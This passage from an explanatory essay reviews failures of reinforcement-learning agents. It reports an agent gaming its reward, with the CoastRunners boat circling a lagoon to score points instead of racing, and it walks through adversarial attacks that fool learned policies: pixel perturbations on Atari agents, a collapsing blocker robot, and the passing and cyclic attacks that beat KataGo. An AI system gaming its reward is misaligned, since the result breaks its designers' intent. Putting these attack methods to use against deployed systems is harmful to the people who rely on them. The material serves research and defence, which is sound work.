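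These later results come from Sony AI and have not been peer reviewed, and five of the nine sessions had no outside umpires. In the four sessions that did, Ace won all its matches against Hirano and Miyuu Kihara, half against Igarashi and a third against Ryuzaki. It lost every match against Ono in one of the internal sessions. Sony AI's claim that Ace is "consistently outperforming professional players" is therefore too strong, although Ace has improved greatly on its earlier record of one game won out of seven.

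Hirano thought a man with a better serve or more power could break through Ace's defence, which fits the trouble it had with fast shots in 2025. She also said she couldn't read its intentions. Players might do better with more practice against it, but the one professional who came back for a second session, Shiomi, did worse. Ace won 75% of its matches against her in February and every match three weeks later.

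The improvements show that the simulator still depended on real play. Sony AI retrained Ace on shots from the 2025 matches and from internal sessions with professionals, and used the new data to correct its models of the ball's flight and bounces. The team also enlarged the networks, fitted stronger motors and cut the delay in locating the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. The original policy had trained partly on recorded human shots, but these came from beginners, coaches and elite players, so Ace had to play stronger opponents before the team could train it on their shots.

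### How narrow the tests were

All these robots succeeded in a setting that their developers or the organisers had fixed in advance.

| System | What was fixed | What is known about other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hand | One hand in a cage with three cameras and a system that tracked its fingertips; a modified cube | An earlier policy for turning blocks did much worse after changes to the hand and simulation |
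| Swift | One mapped track, with the same appearance as during training | A change in lighting can make it fail; it had no training in recovering from crashes |
| MAVLab's drone | One indoor track, with maps supplied in advance | It won with a drone and a track that the team had not designed |
| Ace | One court surrounded by cameras, with even lighting and approved balls | It returned at least one ball that clipped the net; it needed new data and better hardware to beat professionals |

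Ace and Swift are restricted in different ways. Ace faces a great variety of shots, but it can't play in another hall until somebody installs and calibrates its cameras there. Swift carries all its sensors, so it could fly elsewhere, but it would need a map of the new track and probably new training. To make Swift less sensitive to lighting, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training the gate detector and the model of its errors under more varied conditions. The proposal is sensible but would need testing, since the results on one track can't show how well it would work.

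A robot that works only under narrow conditions may be all a factory needs, since the factory can install fixed cameras, control the lighting and use the same parts every day. People are harder to standardise than parts or lighting. Ace's opponents wore goggles and were told to stay on their own side of the court, and a light barrier would have stopped the robot if they had crossed the line. Nobody crossed it during the experiments, so the matches provide no evidence about how safely the arm moves with a person within its reach.

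## Why can a high average hide serious failures?

An average can stay high despite serious failures because it weights each situation by how often it comes up. QT-Opt grasped 96% of new objects, but many of its failures involved a single soft toy. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games, but one team beat it ten times in a row. Training and testing may give almost no weight to a situation that later becomes common or that an opponent creates on purpose.

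### From the test to other conditions

Let x stand for the situation at the start of an episode and f(x) for the chance that the policy fails in it. If situation x comes up in the test with probability p(x), the policy's failure rate there is F = Σ p(x) f(x), a sum over all situations. In use, the same situations come up with different probabilities, q(x). Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*. The failure rate in use is

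Σ q(x) f(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × f(x) ≤ M × F

where M is the largest value of q(x)/p(x), known as the density ratio. A failure with probability F in the test therefore has a probability of at most M × F in use.

Suppose a policy fails once in 10,000 test episodes. If no situation is more than three times as common in use as in the test, the policy fails at most three times in 10,000 episodes of use. If an opponent can make the situations where it fails 10,000 times as likely, the bound becomes 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed 100%. If a situation can occur in use but never occurred in the test, such as a moved bridge in lava world, the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in the test is infinite, and there is no bound.

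The failure rate reaches M × F only if the extra weight falls exactly on the situations where the policy fails. A change in lighting or in customers' orders usually makes some hard situations more common and others rarer. An opponent who studies the policy looks for hard situations, so M × F is a much more realistic forecast when someone is trying to cause failures.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. With random starting poses, a typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. When a search program chose the poses, it found a fall in about 33 episodes. The policy and simulator were the same in both tests, so the choice of starting pose alone made falls more than 3,000 times as frequent.

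### Why training neglects rare failures

If one episode in a million ends in a failure that reduces the score by 100 points, these failures lower the average score by 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001 points. A training batch of 100,000 episodes has a 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 10%, chance of containing at least one such failure. The other 90% or so of batches provide no information about the failure for the training program to use.

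When a batch does contain the failure, its average drops by 0.001 points. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, chance alone typically moves the batch average by about 0.03 points, which is 30 times as much. PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, also limits how far one batch can change the policy, so a single disaster can't change it much.

More data would reduce the noise, but the failure would still barely affect the average. A precaution might prevent the failure completely but lower the score by a thousandth of a point per episode, perhaps because the robot moves slightly more slowly. That is ten times the average loss from the failure, so even a perfect optimiser would drop the precaution.

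The designer could raise the penalty to a million points, which would make the precaution worthwhile. But most batches would still contain no failure, and the occasional batch with one would average 10 points lower, so learning would be very erratic.

Uesato and colleagues trained a humanoid agent for 300,000 episodes. At its final failure rate, it would fall only about three times in that many episodes. It fell much more often earlier in training, but as it improved, training produced less evidence about its remaining weaknesses.

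### Memorised levels

A policy can also fail in ordinary situations because it has learned its training examples too specifically, which is called *overfitting*. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels come from a random generator. Agents were trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested on new levels from the same generator. They overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

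One of these games is CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the right. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues had already measured overfitting in CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained every agent for 256 million time steps and varied only the number of training levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents completed, averaged over five runs, for the better of two standard network designs.

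| Levels in training | Training levels completed | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| A new level every episode | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agents trained on only 100 levels scored highest in training and lowest on new levels, so a developer who looked only at training scores would have chosen the wrong agents.

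Procgen's developers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in many classic video games, so an agent saw level two only after completing level one. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The number of training levels an agent needs depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 levels suffice in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid games, while Procgen requires more than 10,000. But training on enough levels only makes an agent's average performance on new levels match its average in training. The best CoinRun agents still failed on about 2% of levels, and the average doesn't show whether they failed on those levels by chance or every time.

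### A goal learned wrongly

In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earns the same reward as going to the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this version and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

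Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent trained on 100,000 levels, then played 50,000 new ones with the coin in random places and collected it in 59.1% of them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right did almost as well, collecting the coin 55.5% of the time by bumping into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

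Training on many levels did not prevent this, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

These remedies take little effort, but the designer has to know what the agent might learn to pursue instead of the goal. In CoinRun this is easy to see in hindsight, but it was less obvious whether the agents had learned to run to the right or to the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. However, the network's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so its policy and value outputs had learned different substitutes for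 the coin.

Sometimes the training data fits more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. That is a mistake if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, but the agent could not have learned from its training which one mattered.

One response is to ask a person which goal was intended. Armstrong and colleagues' method compares pictures from the new levels with those from training, proposes two possible goals, and has a person choose between them. After further training towards the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. A single answer from a person brought a real improvement, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is proprietary and comes from the company that ran the test.

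### A reward that misses the intent

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a different failure from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was right but the agent failed to earn it. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, an agent earned plenty of reward without ever finishing the race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean racing well. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

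This is the real case behind the small boat race described earlier, in which an agent moves back and forth over one arrow. DeepMind (2020) explains it as a problem with reward shaping, which OpenAI Five's developers also used. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. This means that the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), for example the distance covered along the course, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

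γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting (γ = 1), a boat that goes in a circle gains as much shaping reward on the way out as it loses on the way back, for a net of zero. This keeps the shaping from distorting the main reward, but it doesn't correct flaws in that reward, so the designer would still have to add a reward for finishing the race, which the game's score lacked.

Other mistakes are harder to foresee. Irpan passes on a colleague's story about an agent that learned to leave the room it was supposed to cross. Most rewards inside the room were negative, and leaving ended the episode without a penalty, so leaving at once gave the best available score.

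The problem often appears only after much training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric explanation. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a many-sided solid, and each reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the directions for the written and intended rewards are broadly similar, moving in the first also raises the intended return. Each time the policy reaches a new face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lead away from what the designers intended.

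The same work proposes stopping training before any turn that could reduce the intended reward, given a limit on the angle between the two directions. Stopping early can lose a lot of performance, and the designer has to know the limit, which is difficult when the intended reward is unknown.

In the discussion below the post, John Wentworth objected that the angle misses the main problem. If a written reward U′ is always within ε of the intended reward U, the best policy under U′ scores within 2ε of the best possible under U, so small errors everywhere cause only a small loss. Serious problems arise when the written reward is accurate in familiar situations and completely wrong in others, as in the lagoon. This is also distribution shift, but here the training program causes it. Human players spend most of their time on the course, where points and progress go together, but optimisation moved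 the boat to the lagoon, where it could earn points without making progress.

### Small changes to observations

The policies in the previous examples received accurate observations. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when someone slightly alters the observations. They trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms, then changed the images before they reached the network, without changing the game itself.

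Their main method works out, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would push the network further from its preferred action. It then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

change = ε × sign(∇J)

Here J measures how far the network's output is from its preferred action, and ∇J is how fast J changes with each pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the agent's average score over ten games by half or more.

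Such tiny changes matter because there are so many of them. The network's input was four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose the network multiplied each number by a weight of size w and added up the results. Changing every number by 0.001 in whichever direction does harm would shift the total by about 28w. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel and shift the total by only about 0.17w. Real networks are more complicated but behave roughly like this for small changes to the input. On the game Pong, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found deliberate changes to be orders of magnitude more effective than random noise. A robot that works well with noisy cameras may therefore still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

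Huang and colleagues' strongest attacks require the attacker to know the network's weights and alter its input directly. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered image in that format would erase the change. But attacks designed against one policy often worked on another, though less well, even when the other was trained with a different algorithm. Larger changes to a few pixels, such as drawing a false ball in Pong, were also very effective.

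Researchers beat KataGo by playing legal moves that led it into positions it evaluated incorrectly. Opponents in a real game can do the same, even though they usually can't edit the program's input.

### Competence and specification

Leike and colleagues divide safety problems into robustness and specification problems, which helps to sort these failures. Each of their games has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. The two are the same in robustness problems and differ in specification problems. A useful way to tell which kind of problem a failure belongs to is to check whether it lowers the reward.

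| Failure | Reward when it happens | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised levels | Low | More levels |
| Running past the coin | Low | Levels with the coin elsewhere |
| Altered images in Atari games | Low | Practice with altered images |
| Circling in the lagoon | 20% above human players | A different reward |

In the first three cases, the agent can't earn the stated reward in the new conditions, even if it jumps or steers very well. Developers can search for situations where the reward is low and train the agent on them. This search would never find the lagoon, because the reward there is high. With a more robust policy, the boat would return to the lagoon after every disturbance.

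### Training for the worst outcomes

Developers can train a system to limit bad outcomes instead of maximising its average performance, and two well-developed approaches do this.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share α of episodes. If Z is the return of an episode, then

CVaR(α) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − Z, 0)] / α }

The best value of b is the score that separates the worst share of episodes from the rest. The two policies described at the start both average 0.99, but they are now easy to tell apart. Policy A always scores 0.99, while policy B scores 0 in 1% of episodes and 1 in the others.

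| Share of episodes counted | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| All (the ordinary mean) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Worst 5% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Worst 1% | 0.99 | 0 |

CVaR also equals the lowest mean return the policy could have if each kind of episode became more or less frequent, but none became more than 1/α times as likely. Training on the worst 1% of episodes therefore prepares a policy for shifts with a density ratio of up to 100.

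The main drawback of training with CVaR is that it needs more data. A simple method learns only from episodes below the cut-off, so with α at 1% it uses 1,000 episodes out of a batch of 100,000. Rare failures also remain a problem. If all other episodes score the same, the one-in-a-million failure that loses 100 points lowers the CVaR at 1% by only 0.01. Setting α to one in a million would give the failure its full weight, but nine batches in ten would still contain no example of it. CVaR also can't prepare a policy for anything that never happens in training, and it doesn't correct flaws in the reward.

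The other approach starts from the standard mathematical model of RL, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which specifies the rewards and the probability of each next state after each action. A *robust MDP* replaces those exact probabilities with a set U of possible ones and plans for the worst of them:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) }

Here V(s) is the return that the policy can guarantee from state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for action a. Domain randomisation, by contrast, averages over the possible simulators.

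Suppose a short path beside the lava returns 40 points if the agent doesn't slip and −50 if it does, while a detour always returns 36. If the chance of slipping is 2%, the short path is better, averaging 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 50 = 38.2. If the chance could be anything up to 10%, the short path's average could be as low as 31, so a robust agent takes the detour. Compared with the short path, the detour averages 2.2 points less per episode if the true chance is 2%, and 5 points more if it is 10%.

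The guarantee holds only if the real probabilities lie within U, and making U large enough to ensure this can make the agent very cautious. The formula also lets the worst case vary independently from one state and action to the next. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, makes the calculation manageable but can make the worst case unrealistic. For example, a real floor might be slippery or dry throughout, but the formula makes the agent plan for a floor that is slippery wherever slipping would do the most harm. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such assumptions strongly affect how cautious the resulting policy is and how realistic its worst case is.

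Developers usually can't calculate the minimum for large neural networks, so they train a second agent to disturb the first, for instance by pushing a simulated robot. The first agent learns to resist the disturbances the second finds, which may not include the worst ones.

Training against altered observations has run into this problem. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) set out the formal model, in which the agent acts on the altered state while the environment continues from the true one. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), the early defences were not robust enough against stronger attacks. Later methods also train the attacker by RL, which makes the policy more robust but requires more training in the environment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with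 Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out that under such attacks, there may be no single fixed rule for choosing actions that is best from every state.

### Larger and more varied training

Larger networks and more varied practice improve results under new conditions. In Procgen, larger networks did significantly better on new levels than smaller ones trained on the same number of levels. More recently, Sony AI's table tennis robot did much better against professionals after training with larger networks and new shots, though better hardware also helped. But both results are averages, and the robot's opponents had little time to look for a weakness.

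Work on deliberate attacks gives less reason to expect that scale alone will be enough. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reviews defences, including methods that make attacks part of training, for example by regularly adding altered observations to the stored data. These methods deliberately add harmful variations that ordinary randomness would seldom produce.

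Developers can choose levels and opponents in the same way. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a training method that looks for pairings of level and opponent where the agent has high *regret*, meaning that it scores well below what it could have achieved. Using regret instead of the lowest score avoids training on levels that no agent could win.

Samvelyan also used regret to test TiZero, a strong, already trained agent for a football video game. The search program divided the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position and, in each cell, looked for starting positions where TiZero did much worse than other policies. It found varied weaknesses, including some involving the offside rule. But the program detects a weakness only if one of the comparison policies does better, so it would miss a mistake that TiZero and all those policies make.

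## How does a weak opponent beat a superhuman Go program?

An *adversarial policy* is an agent trained to make one particular opponent fail while playing only legal moves. The attacks on Atari agents described earlier altered the images that reached the network, which an opponent usually can't do. An adversarial policy can influence what its opponent observes only through its own behavior, as a pedestrian influences what a driverless car's cameras see.

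### Robots that won by falling over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea with games between simulated robots. In one, You Shall Not Pass, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line and a two-legged blocker tries to stop it. Each robot observes its own body and the positions of the other's joints. After the two had trained against old versions of each other for at least 680 million time steps, the blocker won 47% of their games.

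The researchers froze the runner's weights and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long as the runner had trained. The new blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of its games.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner. They replaced the readings of the blocker's joints with fixed values from a typical starting position and left everything else unchanged.

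| Blocker | Games won by a runner that sees it | Games won by a runner that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53% | 22% |
| Adversarial | 14% | 99% |

The runner did worse when it could not see a normal blocker, but it was almost unbeatable when it could not see the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker's body on the ground was no real obstacle, so the harm came from the readings of its joints, which led the runner's network to choose bad movements.

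The adversary won by finding particular poses that worked, not just by being unfamiliar. A blocker that moved at random and one that went limp each won less than 1% of games, although the runner had presumably seen little of either in training.

The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less often than ordinary opponents beat them.

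### Reasons to expect better from KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their games, and a small error in one joint can topple a walking robot. A superhuman Go program might be much harder to fool, for three reasons. First, self-play searches for weaknesses, so copies of the program should already have found any easy exploit, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a policy that nobody can exploit. Second, better Go players seem to beat worse ones reliably. Third, tree search lets the program check its network's initial evaluation before it moves.

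*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) targeted KataGo because it was expected to be unusually hard to exploit. Timbers and colleagues had earlier trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. Their attacker won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits per move. But the copy had never played a person, and Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength range from about 300th in the world to slightly better than the top player.

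### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues' attacker plays by the normal rules of Go. During training, it can submit any position to KataGo's network and receive the output, but it can't read the network's weights, which stay fixed throughout. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access.

The attacker, like KataGo, combines a network with a tree search, but it trains only on its own moves in games against KataGo. KataGo's search assumes that both sides play alike. The attacker's search instead uses KataGo's network to choose moves on KataGo's turns, so the attacker can plan to exploit mistakes that a sensible opponent would never make.

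The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to the strongest network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. Evaluating the attacker's network once takes about one forty-eighth of the computation that KataGo's network needs.

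Training the strongest attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took at least 15,881 such days, so the attacker used at most about 14% as much compute. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, already won 94% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The comparison matters because anyone with unlimited compute could beat KataGo simply by training a better Go player.

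### The passing attack

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. It won by exploiting how games end and are scored. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. People then agree which stones are doomed and remove them before counting, but the rules normally used for computer Go skip this step and count every stone still on the board as alive. The attacker secured one corner and scattered hopeless stones through the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, the attacker passed too, and KataGo got no points for that area because the stray stones were still there.

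Wang and colleagues count these games as real defeats, although many Go players would say that KataGo had won. On the players' view, the program passed because the result was settled, as a person would, and lost only on a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these scoring rules more than any other set, that its network receives the rules as an input, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style passing. The network was also badly wrong about the score. In a sample of 250 games, it predicted on average that KataGo would win by about 134 points, when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

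The reply is partly convincing, since KataGo lost under the rules it was set to play by. But the attack is weak evidence about superhuman play, because its success rate fell to 15% when KataGo used just eight visits per move, and by 32 visits it no longer worked.

The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while it still had useful moves. The passing attacker lost all 1,600 of its games against this version. The researchers trained a new attacker against it, which found a weakness that does not depend on how the game is scored.

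### The cyclic attack

Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points beside the group are its *liberties*. The opponent captures the whole group, however large, by filling its last liberty. The new attack captures a very large group in three stages.

1. The attacker places a few stones in an area that KataGo dominates. They look lost, and KataGo surrounds them. KataGo's surrounding stones link up into a ring.
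2. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo mostly ignores this and collects points elsewhere.
3. The attacker fills the ring's liberties until KataGo can no longer save it, then captures the whole ring.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo used 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacker began the inner cluster at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone with a few months' experience might have found.

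In a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. The margin is usually large whichever side wins. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. Its losses are so large because it gives up most of the board to set the trap.

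### Win rates with more search

The attacker used 600 visits per move in all of these games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing restricted? | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits, and every row but the first is well above that threshold. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance, but the decline from 97.3% is clear.

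More search helps because once the search reaches the position where the ring is captured, it no longer depends on the network to judge whether the ring is safe. Until then, the network repeats the same mistake in almost every line. The researchers took ten positions from games against an earlier attacker where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight.

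When KataGo searches more, the attacker can set its trap earlier. In the games KataGo lost with 10 million visits, its last chance to escape came an average of about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the games with less search. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost with 1 million.

### A circle of results

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is very bad at Go and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The team also let the public play it for a month on the Go server KGS. After more than 2,300 games, KGS ranked it at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

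The attacker's search still expected its human opponents to move like KataGo, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the attacker had also done poorly against some early versions of KataGo.

The attacker is much worse than KataGo at Go in general, so it must be exploiting something specific to KataGo. Rerun, by contrast, beat OpenAI Five by being a better player.

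No single rating can describe the attacker. By the Elo formula, winning 97.3% of games against KataGo puts it about 620 points above KataGo, but its games on KGS put it at beginner level. The estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 128 visits or more also relies on Elo ratings, which were linked through a chain of matches between programs. That estimate is probably sound for ordinary opponents, but it doesn't predict how KataGo will do against an opponent like the attacker.

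### Other programs and a human attacker

The researchers also tried the attacker, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The attacker's search also still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so it was planning against the wrong program.

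People have adapted the attack better than the attacking program did. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the program's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. (Wang and colleagues call him a Go expert, while CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) calls him an amateur.) He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win.

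Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anybody. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096. Other players have since used the attack successfully against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

One practical objection to the experiment is that the attacker needed about a million practice games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and its search repeatedly used KataGo's network. No human opponent could do that, and the owner of a private system could make a weakness harder to discover by refusing such access, limiting the number of games or updating the weights. Once somebody has found a weakness, though, it may be easy to exploit. Pelrine learned the method from game records, and it also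 worked against Leela Zero, which the attacker had never trained against. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop a method on a public system and use it on a private one. But all the programs that lost had learned in similar ways, so the method might fail against a private system built differently.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's developer, hypothesizes that the network overcounts the liberties of a group that forms a ring. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to add up its liberties, which it does by passing information from each point to its neighbours, layer by layer. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round. If the network doesn't detect that the information has come back to stones it has already counted, it counts the same liberties again and rates the ring as very safe.

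Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape itself matters. They took positions with a ring and broke it by changing a stone or two, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the intact and broken versions very differently. They then compared the numbers inside the network for each pair. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels (each a grid with one number per point of the board) changed across the whole board. When they made a similar small change to a ring that was already broken, these channels showed nothing unusual.

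This is good evidence that the network responds to rings themselves, but it doesn't confirm that double counting is the reason. Wang and colleagues warn that the error may begin in an earlier layer.

Training probably left the error in place because the positions that expose it are rare. A commenter on the online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argues that judging large rings correctly would take up more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, which isn't worthwhile when they are so rare. The commenter guesses that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of games. The attacker sets one up, or comes within a stone of it, in nearly every game. If the guess is right, these positions are about 1,000 times as frequent against the attacker, and KataGo can lose almost every game to a weakness that could decide at most one ordinary game in 1,000.

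The misjudgement had first come to light in 2020 or 2021, according to Wu, who posted as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum. He says he also found it in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues did not know about it until their attacker found it, and they say nobody knew that a player could produce such positions consistently. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019 without discovering this. KataGo's developers have since added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original attacker but not a retrained one.

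### Human blind spots

Another contributor to the same forum thread pointed out that human understanding has gaps too, possibly different ones. Nobody can play a million games against a fixed copy of a human champion, so we don't know how exploitable champions are. An attacker who could do so might well find a trick that beats one every time.

The results don't show that people are more robust than programs in general, but KataGo's mistake is unusual for such a strong player. Wang and colleagues say that anyone at KataGo's normal level would find the saving moves trivial. A champion who lost a large ring this way would be on guard in the next game, whereas KataGo's weights don't change between games, and JBXKata005 lost to Pelrine repeatedly. People can reasonably assume that a human expert with years of success won't make a beginner's mistake. The games against KataGo show that this assumption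 is unsafe for a learned policy, however strong its record.

### From lost games to real losses

Losing at Go hurts nobody, and the game arguably gives an attacker unusually good conditions, with an opponent who follows a fixed policy, unlimited practice and a clear win at the end. To show why such attacks could matter beyond Go, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) points to fields where RL may soon be used. Failures in automated trading cost the firm Knight Capital $460 million, and faulty autonomous vehicles have killed people. Neither example involved an adversarial policy, so they show that the stakes can be high but not how likely such attacks are.

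The conditions for an attack exist in some of these fields. A rival trader could profit by placing orders that appear in another firm's data, much as the fallen robot's pose appeared in the runner's observations. Gleave and colleagues also note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. This is sensible, but it gives an attacker the fixed target that these methods need.

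Driving is less like Go because it isn't zero-sum. Even the best driving policy can be exploited in one sense, since a pedestrian can make any careful car stop by stepping into the road. An attack on a driving policy would matter only if it caused a failure that a good driver would have avoided, such as a collision.

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they recommend trying the method on strong systems in other domains. Their results therefore don't show how many other policies have a comparable weakness. But KataGo had a better record than most learned policies, and neither its record nor years of public use had revealed that a beginner-level opponent could beat it almost every time.

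## Can the weakness in Go programs be trained away?

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the kind of attack that beats KataGo. Each defence largely stopped the attacks that the program had met in training, but all three lost to new attackers, trained by the same method as before against frozen copies of the defended programs. The new attackers succeeded even though Go seems a good place to repair such a weakness. The program already plays far better than people, opponents can affect it only through legal moves, and the right defence is easy to explain to a novice: capture the attacker's stones inside the ring before the ring itself runs out of liberties.

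### Practice on ring positions

KataGo's developers began the first defence in December 2022. Large rings are rare in self-play, so the developers started 0.08% of the training games from hand-written ring positions. They raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of ring. The original attacker stopped winning, but after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against a network from May 2023 that used 4,096 visits per move.

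Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, which had been trained on ring positions for a year. They started one attacker from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to build rings, hoping it would find a different attack. It learned what they call the *gift attack* and won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. They estimate that KataGo's network is superhuman from about 64 visits.

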